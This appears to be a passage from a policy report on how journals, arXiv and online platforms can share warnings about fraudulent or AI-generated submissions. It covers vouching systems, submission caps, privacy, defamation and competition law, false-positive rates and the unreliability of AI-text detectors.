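The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto built a tool called Vouch for open source software projects. These projects let outsiders propose changes to their code, and they now receive many worthless AI-written proposals. Willison (2026) writes in *Vouch* that people cannot contribute to a project until someone has vouched for them. A project can also "denounce" people to block them. Each project sets its own rules for who may vouch or denounce, and why. According to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, projects can also combine their lists, so someone who has earned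 trust at one project doesn't have to start again at the next.

Denouncing someone adds little protection if they return with a new account, because the project already keeps out people it doesn't know. Denunciations have more effect on people who use their real names and can't easily replace them. If projects share their lists, a contributor who quarrels with one maintainer could lose access to many projects that know nothing about the quarrel.

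Sharing trust also carries a risk, because one project's mistake affects all the others. Suppose 20 projects accept one another's decisions, and each independently has a 2% chance of vouching for a particular fake contributor. The chance that at least one vouches for the fake, which lets it into all 20, is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. Requiring two projects to vouch would cut the chance to about 6%, but honest newcomers would also have to convince two projects.

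A patient attacker can earn trust by doing good work. In 2024 a developer discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression program used in many versions of Linux. Someone calling himself Jia Tan had added it after spending more than two years making useful contributions and becoming one of the program's maintainers. Most people who send AI-written code to dozens of projects will not go to that much trouble, so vouching should work better against them.

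arXiv also uses a form of vouching, which it calls endorsement. A new author could once qualify with nothing more than an academic email address. Since January 2026 new authors have needed an endorsement from an existing author, according to Gault (2026). This makes it harder for a banned author to return under another name. It also makes things harder for a newcomer who knows nobody in the field, such as a self-taught researcher or a student at a university where few people use arXiv.

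### Checking who people are

STM has proposed that journals verify the identities of authors and reviewers, with stricter checks where the risk is greater. Under the framework it published in 2025, researchers could log in through their university, use a university email address or point to an ORCID record that their employer has added information to. Those who could do none of these might show an official document or ask colleagues to confirm who they are.

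The slower routes would mostly affect researchers who are retired, independent or between jobs, and those whose universities do not provide reliable email. This group could be large. Wittau and Seifert found many apparently honest authors who gave only commercial email addresses, though some must also have had university accounts.

When *Clarkesworld* received a flood of AI-written stories, Clarke considered identity services but found that they cost more than most magazines could afford. They also did not cover every region, and he thought that adopting one would amount to banning entire countries.

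Participants in COPE's discussion suggested giving authors something like a credit score, based partly on STM's work on identity and the verified information in ORCID records. They acknowledged that the score would have to distinguish a retraction the author requested from one for misconduct. They also saw a problem with new researchers, who have no record to score. A newly created persona has no record either, so a venue could not use the score to tell it apart from a genuine new researcher.

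A document check would have exposed the engineer with the shortened surname, and probably "Margaux Blanchard" too, though not a paper mill's customers.

### arXiv's cap on submissions

A submission cap does not require anyone to judge whether an author is honest. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month. It has also limited each person to three active submissions at a time since 2024, as theHigherGeometer (2026) notes on Mastodon. The cap covers all subjects and includes papers that arXiv rejects. It counts only papers that a person submits themselves, so a researcher can still co-author any number that others submit. Revised versions have a separate limit.

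Boboris (2026) explains the reasons for the cap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The work of writing a paper used to limit how many one person could submit, and volunteer moderators restricted the few people who sent far more. AI has made the old limit meaningless. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

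Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says in a statement quoted by Gault that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers. He says they take up so much of the moderators' time that other authors can wait days or weeks.

Avasthi (2026), a biologist, argues that if a few authors cause the trouble, arXiv should restrict those authors. She points out that submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years while other categories about doubled, yet the same cap applies to all. The cap can delay a laboratory that finishes three papers at once after two years of work, or a student who wants to post the chapters of a thesis. A rejected paper uses up half of the month's allowance, whereas a paper withdrawn before publication does not count. Avasthi fears that authors will therefore hold back unusual work that a moderator might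 reject.

Anyone with co-authors can get around the cap without using a false name. arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate who submits, and telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to divide submissions among their members. Avasthi notes that paper mills can rotate submitters in the same way. A mill with 40 papers to post in a month would need 20 people, and each paper already has several paying customers as authors. The cap most restricts people who work alone, whether they are independent researchers or are flooding arXiv with AI-written papers. Someone flooding arXiv could open a second account, but it would need an endorsement.

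In October, the first month of the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 3% a month over the previous two years. The cap had no obvious effect on the total, though one month is too short to be sure.

The cap may still have partly worked. If everyone kept to two papers, at least 21,076 people submitted the October total, so a handful of prolific authors cannot account for most of the volume. A cap aimed at heavy submitters could reduce their share, and save moderators a lot of work, while the total kept rising because more people were submitting. Checking this would require arXiv to publish how many papers before October came from people who submitted more than two a month, and how many of those papers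 its moderators rejected.

Nobody has shown whether authors who reached the cap took their other papers to different preprint servers. An increase in submissions at those servers would not prove it, because open repositories in general are receiving more submissions per author, as Boboris notes. Staff at another server could look for authors who had submitted two papers to arXiv in a given month and whose uploads to their own server rose after 1 October. They could see the papers that arXiv had posted, but they would need arXiv's help to count the rejected ones.

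## Confidentiality, privacy, defamation and competition law

arXiv could help another preprint server find out where refused authors go, but only by handing over the names of people whose papers it had rejected. Before a venue does that, it has to check what it promised those people, whether privacy law allows the disclosure, whether its message accuses anyone, and whether the venues are in effect agreeing to shut somebody out. The answers vary by country, so a scheme with members in several countries is safest if it follows the strictest rules that apply to any of them.

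### Promises to authors and users

In English law, people who receive private information in circumstances that make it clearly confidential must not use it or pass it on without permission, unless the public interest justifies it. An unpublished manuscript easily qualifies as private information. American authors and users are more likely to rely on a contract or a promise in a privacy policy.

A manuscript can also be worth a lot of money. In 1984 the biotechnology company Cistron submitted a paper on an immune protein to *Nature*, and one of the reviewers worked for a competitor, Immunex. Cistron later accused Immunex of using the paper's data in patent applications. Immunex denied wrongdoing but paid $21 million in 1996 to settle the case.

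Publishers' own promises can be stricter than the law. Under STM's ethical principles, published around 2013 and quoted in a court's *Memorandum & Order* (Gonzalez, 2026), journals may disclose information about a submitted manuscript only to the corresponding author, reviewers, editorial advisers and the publisher, a list that does not include other publishers. A journal that copied this wording into its own policy and then joined STM's Integrity Hub would break its promise to authors unless its terms also allowed the screening.

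A venue that changes its terms still has a problem with material it received under the old ones. Gateway Learning, which sold a reading course, promised not to pass on customers' details, rented them to marketers, and then rewrote its privacy policy to permit this. In 2004 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) called it an unfair practice to apply the new policy to details collected under the old one, and the company settled. A venue that joins a sharing scheme should therefore start with material it receives after changing its terms. The database of rejected manuscripts that Wittau and colleagues proposed would be easier to build from future rejections than from past ones.

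The US Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that carry messages for the public from disclosing what users wrote, but lets them give other account records, such as a name or email address, to anyone except the government. Exceptions include consent and reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). It is less clear how the Act applies to conversations with a chatbot, so an AI company needs legal advice before sharing users' prompts.

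Terms of submission can permit sharing if they are specific. A journal could tell authors that it sends the full text and author list to a named screening service, that the service compares them with manuscripts at other publishers, that editors may contact each other about a match, and when the service deletes the data. A vague sentence about sharing information with partners gives the journal less protection, because an author could not have known what it meant. The terms also bind only the people who accept them. The corresponding author usually accepts them on behalf of all the authors, but a researcher whose name a paper mill used without permission has not agreed to them.

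### A lawful basis for sharing personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Britain's version of it cover any information about an identifiable person and require a lawful basis for sharing it. Consent is a poor basis for fighting fraud because a fraudster can refuse or withdraw it. Most schemes therefore have to rely on "legitimate interests". Under Article 6(1)(f), the publisher or platform must have a genuine interest, the sharing must be necessary for it, and the interests of the person concerned must not outweigh that interest. The GDPR's preamble lists preventing fraud as a legitimate interest.

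The requirement that sharing be necessary limits what venues can exchange. If two venues can recognise a picture by its hash, they do not need to exchange the uploader's name. If they can find shared customers by private set intersection, neither needs the other's whole list.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 simplifies some data sharing. It lists purposes, including preventing crime, for which an organisation no longer has to weigh its interests against those of the person whose data it shares. The sharing must still be necessary, and much publishing misconduct, such as ordinary plagiarism, is not a crime.

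The EU gives extra protection to data about criminal offences. Under Article 10 of the GDPR, a private organisation may process such data only if EU or national law authorises this and provides safeguards. An entry reading "sold sexual images of children" clearly falls under the rule, while "submitted the same paper twice" probably does not. Many cases are less clear, because selling authorship or inventing data may be fraud in one country and only professional misconduct in another.

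The GDPR also limits secrecy. A venue that receives someone's details from another venue must normally tell that person within a month. It can delay if telling them would seriously undermine the purpose of the sharing, for example by warning a suspect during an investigation. This exception does not justify keeping a whole list secret permanently.

### The Dutch permit for shared ban lists

The Netherlands has unusually detailed rules on ban lists. They matter to publishing because Elsevier, one of the largest publishers, is a Dutch company.

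A Dutch business may keep a blacklist for its own use without a permit. According to the Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *Creating a blacklist*, the business needs a legitimate interest, must have no less intrusive way of achieving its aim, and must be able to prove that its interests outweigh the listed person's privacy. It must tell people they are on the list, and they can ask to see their entry and have it corrected or deleted.

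The business needs a permit from the Dutch Data Protection Authority to share the list if the entries concern crime or "unlawful or nuisance behaviour". The second category could cover much of what journals and platforms ban people for, even when the conduct is not criminal. The business must first assess the privacy risks and write a protocol for handling the data. If the risks are high, the authority investigates before deciding. It publishes a register of the permits it has granted and refused.

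Under the legal test reproduced on the Dutch site Privacy-Web, sharing must be necessary for a weighty interest of the organisations receiving the data, and the safeguards must prevent disproportionate harm to the privacy of the people listed. The authority can attach conditions. According to an older guide on the site, based on pre-GDPR law, a protocol should go beyond repeating the statute and explain how the particular list works, in language that everyone who deals with it can understand.

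The authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, does grant permits. It gave one, with conditions, to Ugly Mugs Nederland, a system for warning sex workers about dangerous clients. Its decision records that the health charity behind the system had submitted a risk assessment and a protocol. According to Security Management's *Privacywaakhond akkoord met protocol om criminaliteit te weren uit havens*, the authority has also approved a protocol for ports and airports, many of which already had their own lists of people caught in drug crime but could not simply exchange them. Organisations that follow the protocol can now get a permit.

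Both permits cover organisations facing the same danger. According to a legal guide on Privacy-Web, the authority is very unlikely to let anyone share criminal data with a completely different industry. Dutch publishers might therefore get permission to warn one another about a person who sells forged papers, but would find it much harder to warn an AI company or a social platform.

Suppose several Dutch publishers wanted to share the names of everyone they had caught submitting a paper-mill manuscript. They would have a serious interest in keeping such papers out, but would struggle to show that the list was necessary, because most of the people on it would be one-time customers. A shorter list of brokers, and of editors whom an investigation had found working with them, would be easier to justify.

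Publishers and platforms would also need a standard of evidence. In a 2009 case about the financial industry's warning register, the Dutch Supreme Court required more than a reasonable suspicion of guilt before a company could record someone for fraud. The Dutch tax authority kept a list of possible fraudsters without such a standard. The list mixed facts with suspicions, and people who were on it through no fault of their own could not get off, according to the 2021 annual report of the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The regulator fined the tax authority €3.7 million in 2022.

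### When a score counts as a decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU weakened many venues' assumption that they are safe as long as a shared flag is only advice. The case (C-634/21) concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency about the score, it gave her only general information. SCHUFA argued that it produced the score but the lender made the decision.

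Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The court held that producing the agency's score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise neither company would be answerable, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would claim to have decided nothing.

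The same reasoning could apply to a shared flag if software produces it by evaluating a person, the second venue relies on it heavily, and the consequences are serious. The closest parallel would be a system that estimates how likely a new customer is to be someone another company banned. An entry an editor makes after an investigation is not automated. A tool such as Papermill Alarm falls in between because it rates a manuscript rather than its authors, although the authors bear the consequences. No ruling has settled whether losing a submission or a social media account is serious enough, but losing a bank account probably is.

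Human review of each flag helps only if the reviewer can reject it and sometimes does. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had noted that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. A venue should therefore give reviewers the underlying evidence and record how often they reject a flag. The operator of the list should ask for these figures, since under the SCHUFA ruling the operator may be the decision-maker.

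In a separate judgment the same day (C-26/22 and C-64/22), the court ruled that SCHUFA could not keep records of court-ordered debt discharges for longer than the public insolvency register did. The register deleted them after six months, but SCHUFA kept its copies for three years. By analogy, a venue that copies another's ban should delete its copy when the original ban ends.

A 2025 ruling in an Austrian case (C-203/22) gave people the right to an explanation of how an automated system had used their data. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. Publishers that don't want paper mills to learn which warning signs they look for could face the same procedure if their software makes the decision.

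### The construction industry's secret list

In February 2009 Britain's data protection regulator searched the office of the Consulting Association, a small organisation, and found a card index of 3,213 construction workers. More than 40 companies had been using it to check job applicants. Many cards recorded union activity or complaints about safety, and some contained gossip about people's private lives. The workers did not know about the list, so they could not correct mistakes, and many had spent years wondering why nobody would hire them.

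The man who ran the blacklist was fined £5,000 for failing to register with the regulator. The companies paid far more, and in 2016 several of the largest apologised in the High Court and settled with more than 700 workers. By then, Britain had banned lists of union members compiled to discriminate against them.

The companies didn't have to agree to reject anyone. Each could make its own decision, but the workers were still shut out of much of the industry because every company consulted the same cards. A list of fraudulent authors has a better purpose, but it could exclude people unfairly in the same way if editors added those who were merely difficult, such as people who complain about reviewers or criticise the journal. A scheme can reduce this risk by accepting only a fixed set of reasons for listing someone, allowing no free comments, and telling people when it lists them.

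### Facts and accusations

A message to another venue can be defamatory even if only one person reads it. In England, the person it names must show that it caused or was likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. The sender has a defence if they can prove that the message is true. English courts distinguish between saying that someone is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, and that there are grounds to investigate, and the sender has to prove whichever of these the message conveys.

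An editor could write: "We received this manuscript on 3 March with authors A and B. You published the same text in June with authors C and D." The journal's records would prove both sentences. The editor probably could not prove that "C and D bought this paper from a mill", even if it were true. Marking somebody "paper mill" in a shared database can make the same accusation, even if the form has no room for comment. A second venue that repeats the accusation cannot escape responsibility by saying that it only passed on what the first had told it, because English law treats repeating an allegation much like making it.

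Both English and American law protect some statements that turn out to be false. English law's qualified privilege lets someone with a duty or interest in giving information share it with someone who has a matching interest in receiving it. Many American states recognise a similar privilege for people with a common interest. Two editors considering the same manuscript should qualify. The protection does not apply if the sender acts with malice, which includes knowing the statement is false, and it may not cover statements to people who had no need to know.

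*Clift v Slough Borough Council*, decided by the English Court of Appeal in 2010, concerned a list much like the ones venues might share. The council put Jane Clift on its register of violent people after she had an angry dispute with a council official, and sent her entry to staff in several departments and to outside organisations. The courts accepted that it could warn employees who might have to deal with her, but not the others, so she won £12,000 even though the jury did not find malice. As a public body, the council had to respect her right to private life under human rights law, which does not bind a private publisher in the same way, but the case is still a good reason to choose recipients carefully.

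AIJR's public list of banned authors is harder to defend on this ground because anyone can read it. The publisher would probably have to prove that each entry is true.

Showing the evidence behind an accusation also helps to defend against defamation claims. In September 2024 a federal judge in Massachusetts dismissed defamation claims by Francesca Gino, a Harvard professor, against the university and three academics who had accused her on their blog, Data Colada, of falsifying data. American law protects opinions based on disclosed facts, and the bloggers had published their evidence so that readers could judge it for themselves. Recipients of a database flag cannot do this if the flag comes without evidence.

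COPE warns editors about defamation claims and advises them to send facts without inferences. A shared database can follow this advice by using a form with separate fields for what the venue observed and the status of its investigation. It should also record who has viewed each entry, so that any correction can be sent to all of them.

### Joint refusals and independent decisions

Competition law restricts agreements between competitors. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has a similar rule. These rules can apply to a group boycott, in which companies jointly refuse to deal with someone. American courts condemn some boycotts almost automatically, especially when the companies control something their target needs to compete. They judge others by weighing the harm to competition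 against the benefits.

Two US Supreme Court decisions show when sharing information becomes a boycott. In 1925 the court allowed cement manufacturers to exchange information about builders who abused a type of contract to get cheap cement they were not entitled to. The manufacturers wanted to protect themselves from fraud and had not agreed how to respond. In 1941 the court ruled against a guild of dress designers whose members refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The guild had its own investigators and tribunal, as a careful ban-list scheme might, but the court held that even a real wrong by the copyists would not justify the boycott.

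European law also permits some shared records. In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), a case about a register that let Spanish lenders check borrowers' debts, the Court of Justice found that such a register does not in principle restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, the lenders cannot identify each other from the data, and all of them can join on equal terms. Academic publishing is fairly concentrated, and the Integrity Hub has to identify the other publisher when it finds a duplicate, so this ruling may not cover publishers. They can at least keep prices, acceptance rates and business plans out of the exchange and admit small publishers on fair terms.

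### Uddin v. Elsevier

Four researchers sued six large publishers and STM in New York in 2024 over several publishing practices, including the rule against submitting a manuscript to two journals at once. They argued that authors who could submit to several journals would get faster decisions and better terms. A win could have undermined the main reason for the Hub's duplicate check.

Judge Hector Gonzalez dismissed the case on 30 January 2026 and did not let the researchers amend their complaint. They had relied on STM's written principles as direct proof that the publishers had an agreement. Gonzalez found that the principle on simultaneous submission was "designed to guide, not govern", and that the document left editors responsible for their own decisions. Without an agreement, he did not need to consider whether the rule was reasonable, so the ruling does not establish that publishers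 may jointly ban simultaneous submission.

Part of his reasoning looks weak. He read the principle as accepting that simultaneous submissions are "sometimes justifiable", but in the passage he quotes, those words refer to publishing an article in a second journal. Under the principle, simultaneous submission is "unacceptable".

The researchers have appealed. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that supports them, told the appeal court in June that STM requires its members to follow the principles. If that is right, an earlier ruling by the same court could help the researchers. That ruling treated a football association's policy as direct evidence of an agreement when members had bound themselves to obey it. The institute also notes that the complaint describes duplicate-detection software as one way publishers enforce the rule. If the appeal succeeds, the case would resume,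 and the publishers might have to show that the rule's benefits, such as avoiding wasted peer review, justify its effect on authors.

The Hub is easier to defend if it reports a match and leaves each publisher to decide what to do. Publishers that independently adopt the same penalty have not made an agreement, but a court can infer one from similar behaviour combined with other evidence, such as frequent contact between competitors. An integrity group should therefore keep minutes, discuss methods and cases but not penalties, and never ask a member why it accepted an author others had banned.

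### The FTC and coordinated moderation

Platforms in the United States also face scrutiny from the FTC, which in February 2025 began an inquiry into how technology companies restrict users because of their speech or affiliations (Gilman, *Antitrust at the Agencies*, 2025). Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in an interview that a platform's tendency to censor does not by itself prove that it has market power or abuses it. ProMarket's *The FTC Is Threatening Free Speech* (2025) opposes Ferguson's campaign but accepts that the FTC could have a role if platforms colluded on moderation.

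In April 2026 the FTC accused the advertising agencies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of using trade associations to impose common "brand safety" standards, according to PYMNTS's *Ad Agencies Resolve FTC Charges of Illegal Digital Ad Boycotts*. It later made similar allegations against Havas, the last of the six biggest agencies to accept an order, according to the FTC.

The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), which binds WPP's American media-buying business, indicates what the commission objects to. WPP may not agree with other agencies to avoid a publisher because of its news or political commentary, and it may not use exclusion lists based on political viewpoint. It may follow a list that a client has drawn up on political grounds, but may not offer that list to another client. It may still make its own everyday business decisions. The viewpoint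 restrictions expressly do not apply to "fraudulent content".

WPP admitted no wrongdoing, and the order binds nobody else. No court ruled on the FTC's claims before the companies settled, and a judge had dismissed a similar lawsuit from X a few weeks earlier, according to *FTC pushes ad agencies into dropping brand safety rules* (Peters, 2026). Lambert and Cooper (2026) argue in *Fake News* that the FTC's wider campaign is likely to fail in court. Still, sharing a list of fake bank websites is legally much safer than sharing a list of "misinformation" sources.

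A company that decides alone still faces some legal risk. In August 2026 the FTC was reportedly considering suing YouTube over the platform's own decisions to remove videos (MediaPost, *FTC Mulls Crackdown On YouTube Content Moderation*, 2026).

### Laws that protect sharing

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies that share technical signs of cyberattacks the kind of protection that publishers and platforms might want. Companies that follow its rules are protected from lawsuits over the sharing, and exchanging this information with each other does not break antitrust law. Before sharing, they must remove personal information not directly related to the threat.

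The Act covers very little of the misuse this report discusses, because it applies to threats to computer systems and the information on them and excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms. It covers phishing addresses and malware, but not fabricated manuscripts or sexual deepfakes. An AI company that bans someone for trying to get around its model's restrictions probably could not rely on the Act unless that person was also attacking a computer system.

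Even this protection is temporary. The Act lapsed for several weeks in late 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. The latest extension runs only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Business groups want Congress to add a ten-year renewal to the annual defence bill (Starks, November 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). A company that relies on the Act needs to know which exchanges it would stop if the protection lapsed again.

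Other protections are also narrow. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets American banks that have registered with the government warn each other about suspected money laundering and terrorist financing. Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 protects banks and some other businesses from claims for breach of confidence when they share information about economic crime, but these businesses must still obey data protection law. Neither law was written for journals, and most platforms and AI companies also fall outside them.

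Section 230 of America's Communications Decency Act protects companies that supply tools for blocking objectionable material. In 2009 a federal appeals court applied it to the security company Kaspersky, whose software had blocked another company's program. Ten years later the same court refused to protect blocking that was allegedly meant to harm a competitor. Section 230 might protect a shared filter, but it probably would not protect a company that accuses a named person in its own words.

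### Legal risk by type of information

These ratings are rough judgements for venues in the EU, Britain and the United States. They apply only if the venue obtained the information lawfully and its terms permit the sharing.

| Risk | What a venue shares | Main legal concern | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Published retractions, with the reason | Outdated or misread records | Link to the notice and copy corrections |
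| Low | Addresses of scam websites, without personal details | Wrongly listing a real business | Check the site and let its owner object |
| Low | Hashes of child abuse images that trained staff have checked | Limits on scanning, especially in the EU | Use an authorised list and confirm that scanning is lawful |
| Medium | Manuscripts under review, for a duplicate check | Confidentiality and competition | Tell authors, delete the data promptly and let each publisher decide |
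| Medium | Facts about one case, sent to an editor who needs them | Privacy and defamation | Leave out accusations and limit the recipients |
| Medium | Account details linked to a confirmed, serious breach | Privacy, including the rules on offences | Share only what is necessary and make each recipient investigate |
| High | Automated scores for people, which other venues usually follow | The SCHUFA ruling | Give reviewers the evidence and real power to disagree |
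| High | A ban list of named people | Privacy and defamation; a permit in the Netherlands | Set a standard of proof, notify people and give every entry an end date |
| High | Names passed between unrelated industries | Necessity, and the rules on offences | Share hashes or methods instead of names |
| High | An agreement that every member will refuse the same people | Competition law | Share evidence and leave the decision to each venue |

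## Acting on a shared warning without punishing the innocent

A venue that may lawfully receive a warning must still decide what to do about the person it concerns, who may be innocent. Suppose 2% of 100,000 submissions are fraudulent. A check that catches 80% of the fraudulent submissions and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would produce 1,600 correct flags and 980 false ones, so about 38% of the flagged submissions would be honest.

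If a reviewer examines the evidence a second time and confirms 95% of the correct flags but only 5% of the false ones, 1,520 correct flags and 49 false ones remain. The false share falls to 3%, but the reviewer also clears 80 actual frauds.

If 20 venues screen an honest person and each has a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging her, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%. If she is flagged and the venues act separately, she will probably lose access to only one. If they all refuse everyone on a shared list, that one error shuts her out of all 20. Sharing therefore raises the average number of refusals per honest person from 0.1 to 1.9, even though each venue's own error rate is unchanged.

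The venues could exclude people only after two venues have flagged them. That would cut her risk of exclusion from 9.5% to about 0.45%. It would barely slow the response to a persistent fraudster, who would collect two flags in two or three attempts if each venue had an 80% chance of catching each attempt. But the flags have to be independent. If all 20 venues run the same software, the second flag may only repeat the first one's mistake, and a venue that flags someone because of another venue's warning adds no evidence.

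### Guilt by association

Some checks flag a paper because of its links to other papers. The Feet of Clay Detector looks for papers that cite retracted work, and its developer has posted public comments on more than 1,700 of them. In *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, Mohasel Arjomandi (2026) counted how many references each of 10.5 million biomedical papers made to papers retracted by the end of January 2024, then checked which of the 10.5 million were themselves retracted over the next 33 months.

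Journals retracted 0.035% of the papers that cited no retracted work and 0.27% of those that cited one retracted paper, a rate more than seven times as high. A journal that refused every paper in the second group would turn away about 373 papers that were not retracted for each one that was. Some of the 373 may also deserve retraction, since journals are slow to retract and miss many bad papers. But even if journals had retracted only one in ten of the papers that deserved it, more than 97% of the papers in the second group would be sound.

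The flag also misses most of the papers it is meant to find, because 84% of the papers that journals later retracted had cited no retracted work. And it catches many review articles, which cover a whole literature, including its flawed papers. Reviews made up 70% of the papers with five or more retracted references, and journals almost never retracted them. Even with reviews excluded, journals retracted only 2.3% of the papers with five or more retracted references.

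Part of the link between citations and retractions arises because journals tend to retract papers in batches and papers in the same journal tend to cite each other. Among papers from the same journal and year, those that cited retracted work had roughly three times the odds of being retracted, and those cited by a retracted paper had nearly four times the odds. Authors cannot choose who cites them, so a venue that held such citations against them would penalise them for other people's actions. Mohasel Arjomandi treats either link as a reason to examine a paper, not as evidence against it.

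### Stolen names and stolen accounts

Paper mills sometimes add a respected researcher's name to a paper to make it look credible. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher who has taught at Stanford, learned from a reporter at RealClearInvestigations that a Sage journal had retracted a paper with his name on it. The paper was about software for assessing spoken English, and he did not know any of the four other authors. Xiao-Yun Lu, a retired Berkeley researcher, found his name on two retracted papers. He wrote to the lead author, a former colleague, who apologised and promised not to use his name again but defended the papers as original work.

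A list compiled from retractions would include both men. Retraction notices often don't help clear anyone, because publishers can establish that somebody manipulated the process without finding out which authors knew. Whole research groups can be victims too. arXiv's scientific director told CERN Courier that outsiders have sometimes put a large scientific collaboration's name on a paper without informing it.

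Two researchers with the same name can look like one person, especially if they work at the same university. A stolen social media account causes a similar problem, because the thief's uploads are linked to the owner's email address, phone number and payment card. Companies exchange these details to recognise an offender elsewhere, so the owner could lose accounts that the thief never used.

### AI-text detectors

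Software that estimates whether AI wrote a text can lead to many false accusations. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) reports a test of seven detectors on 91 essays that people wrote for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds.

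All seven detectors misclassified the same 18 of the 91 essays. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have all misclassified about three at most. An editor who ran several of the detectors on one of those 18 essays would have got the same wrong answer each time and felt sure of it.

Detectors have changed since 2023, and they differ enormously. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 of them on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much influence. The share they wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100%. Professional editing by people made matters worse with some detectors and better with others. One detector's rate rose from 25% to 32% after editing, while another's fell from 17% to 8%. A warning that "a detector flagged this manuscript" therefore means very little unless it names the detector. (One of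 the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.)

The bias against non-native writers is not universal either. It is thought to arise because some detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use simpler, more predictable words. But *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) reports that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were less predictable on average than those by native speakers. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector, has reported a significant difference only for texts under 300 words. The same paper raises the concern that people and detectors may mistake autistic people's writing for AI output, though the evidence so far is anecdotal.

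The leading commercial detectors do much better on text written without AI. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any original research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. When an AI had lightly edited the same kind of abstract, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. But the two caught fewer than 4% of AI rewrites that had been reworded to escape detection. These detectors may therefore flag an honest researcher who used a chatbot to correct her English and miss a paper mill that disguised its text.

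The false positive rate also depends on which results a venue counts as AI. Both companies' detectors can label a text "mixed" as well as "AI" or "human". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very few false positives for the "AI" label. When the researchers also counted GPTZero's "mixed" labels and less confident results, its false positive rate rose about tenfold. If the first venue reports only that a text was flagged as AI, the second can't tell how strong the result was.

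Venues should share evidence that the accused author can try to explain, such as an invented reference or a fabricated image, rather than a score from an AI detector. A plagiarism checker points to matching passages that anyone can compare, but a detector gives only a score, which the author has no way to answer even when it is accurate. An accurate score also doesn't show wrongdoing, because AI assistance is not in itself misuse.

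### Instagram users accused of child abuse offences

In 2025, Meta wrongly accused many Instagram users of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation and banned their accounts. More than 500 people contacted the BBC about mistaken or disputed bans of various kinds, and it reported some of their stories in *Angry, confused and worried about police*. More than 36,000 people had signed a petition. Meta admitted a problem with Facebook Groups but denied a wider one, so nobody outside the company knows how many bans were wrong.

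One of the users, a 21-year-old woman in Texas, wondered whether the cause was a picture of herself and a friend in bikini tops. Meta never told her which post had broken the rules. It restored her account about seven hours after the BBC asked about the case.

A former teacher in London lost his account in May and spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator then checked the case and upheld the ban. Meta restored the account at the end of July, apologised and told him he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked about his experience, Meta banned him again, this time from Facebook as well. He feared that the police would come to his door.

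The BBC does not report that Meta shared any of these people's details with other companies. But Meta is a major contributor to Lantern, which relies on each company's staff to confirm a breach before they upload a signal. The teacher's case shows that staff can confirm a breach by mistake. If Meta had sent his details to Lantern, other companies could have started investigating him before Meta apologised.

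### Grading and checking the evidence

The venue that sends a warning should grade its evidence so that recipients know how far they can rely on it. A simple scale would distinguish an automated match, a match that staff have confirmed, and a finding against a person who has had a chance to answer. If software produced the match, the sender should name the tool and give the full result. Most warnings will be of the first two kinds, which can justify a closer look or action against a particular item but not a ban.

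Recipients also need to know how often each sender is wrong. Publishers and platforms could copy the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives priority to reports of illegal content from "trusted flaggers", organisations with proven expertise. According to the text published by the Council of the EU, a platform must tell the national regulator if a flagger sends many inaccurate reports. The regulator can suspend the flagger's status while it investigates, and must let the flagger respond before revoking it. A group of journals could similarly stop circulating warnings from a member whose warnings often proved false.

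The second venue then has to review the evidence itself. Its reviewer should see the manuscript, picture or account activity before reading the first venue's conclusion, because knowing that a colleague has found someone guilty makes it hard to judge the case afresh. The venue can test its reviewers by occasionally including a case it knows to be innocent. The second review adds nothing if reviewers also find misuse in most of those cases.

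### Notice and a chance to answer

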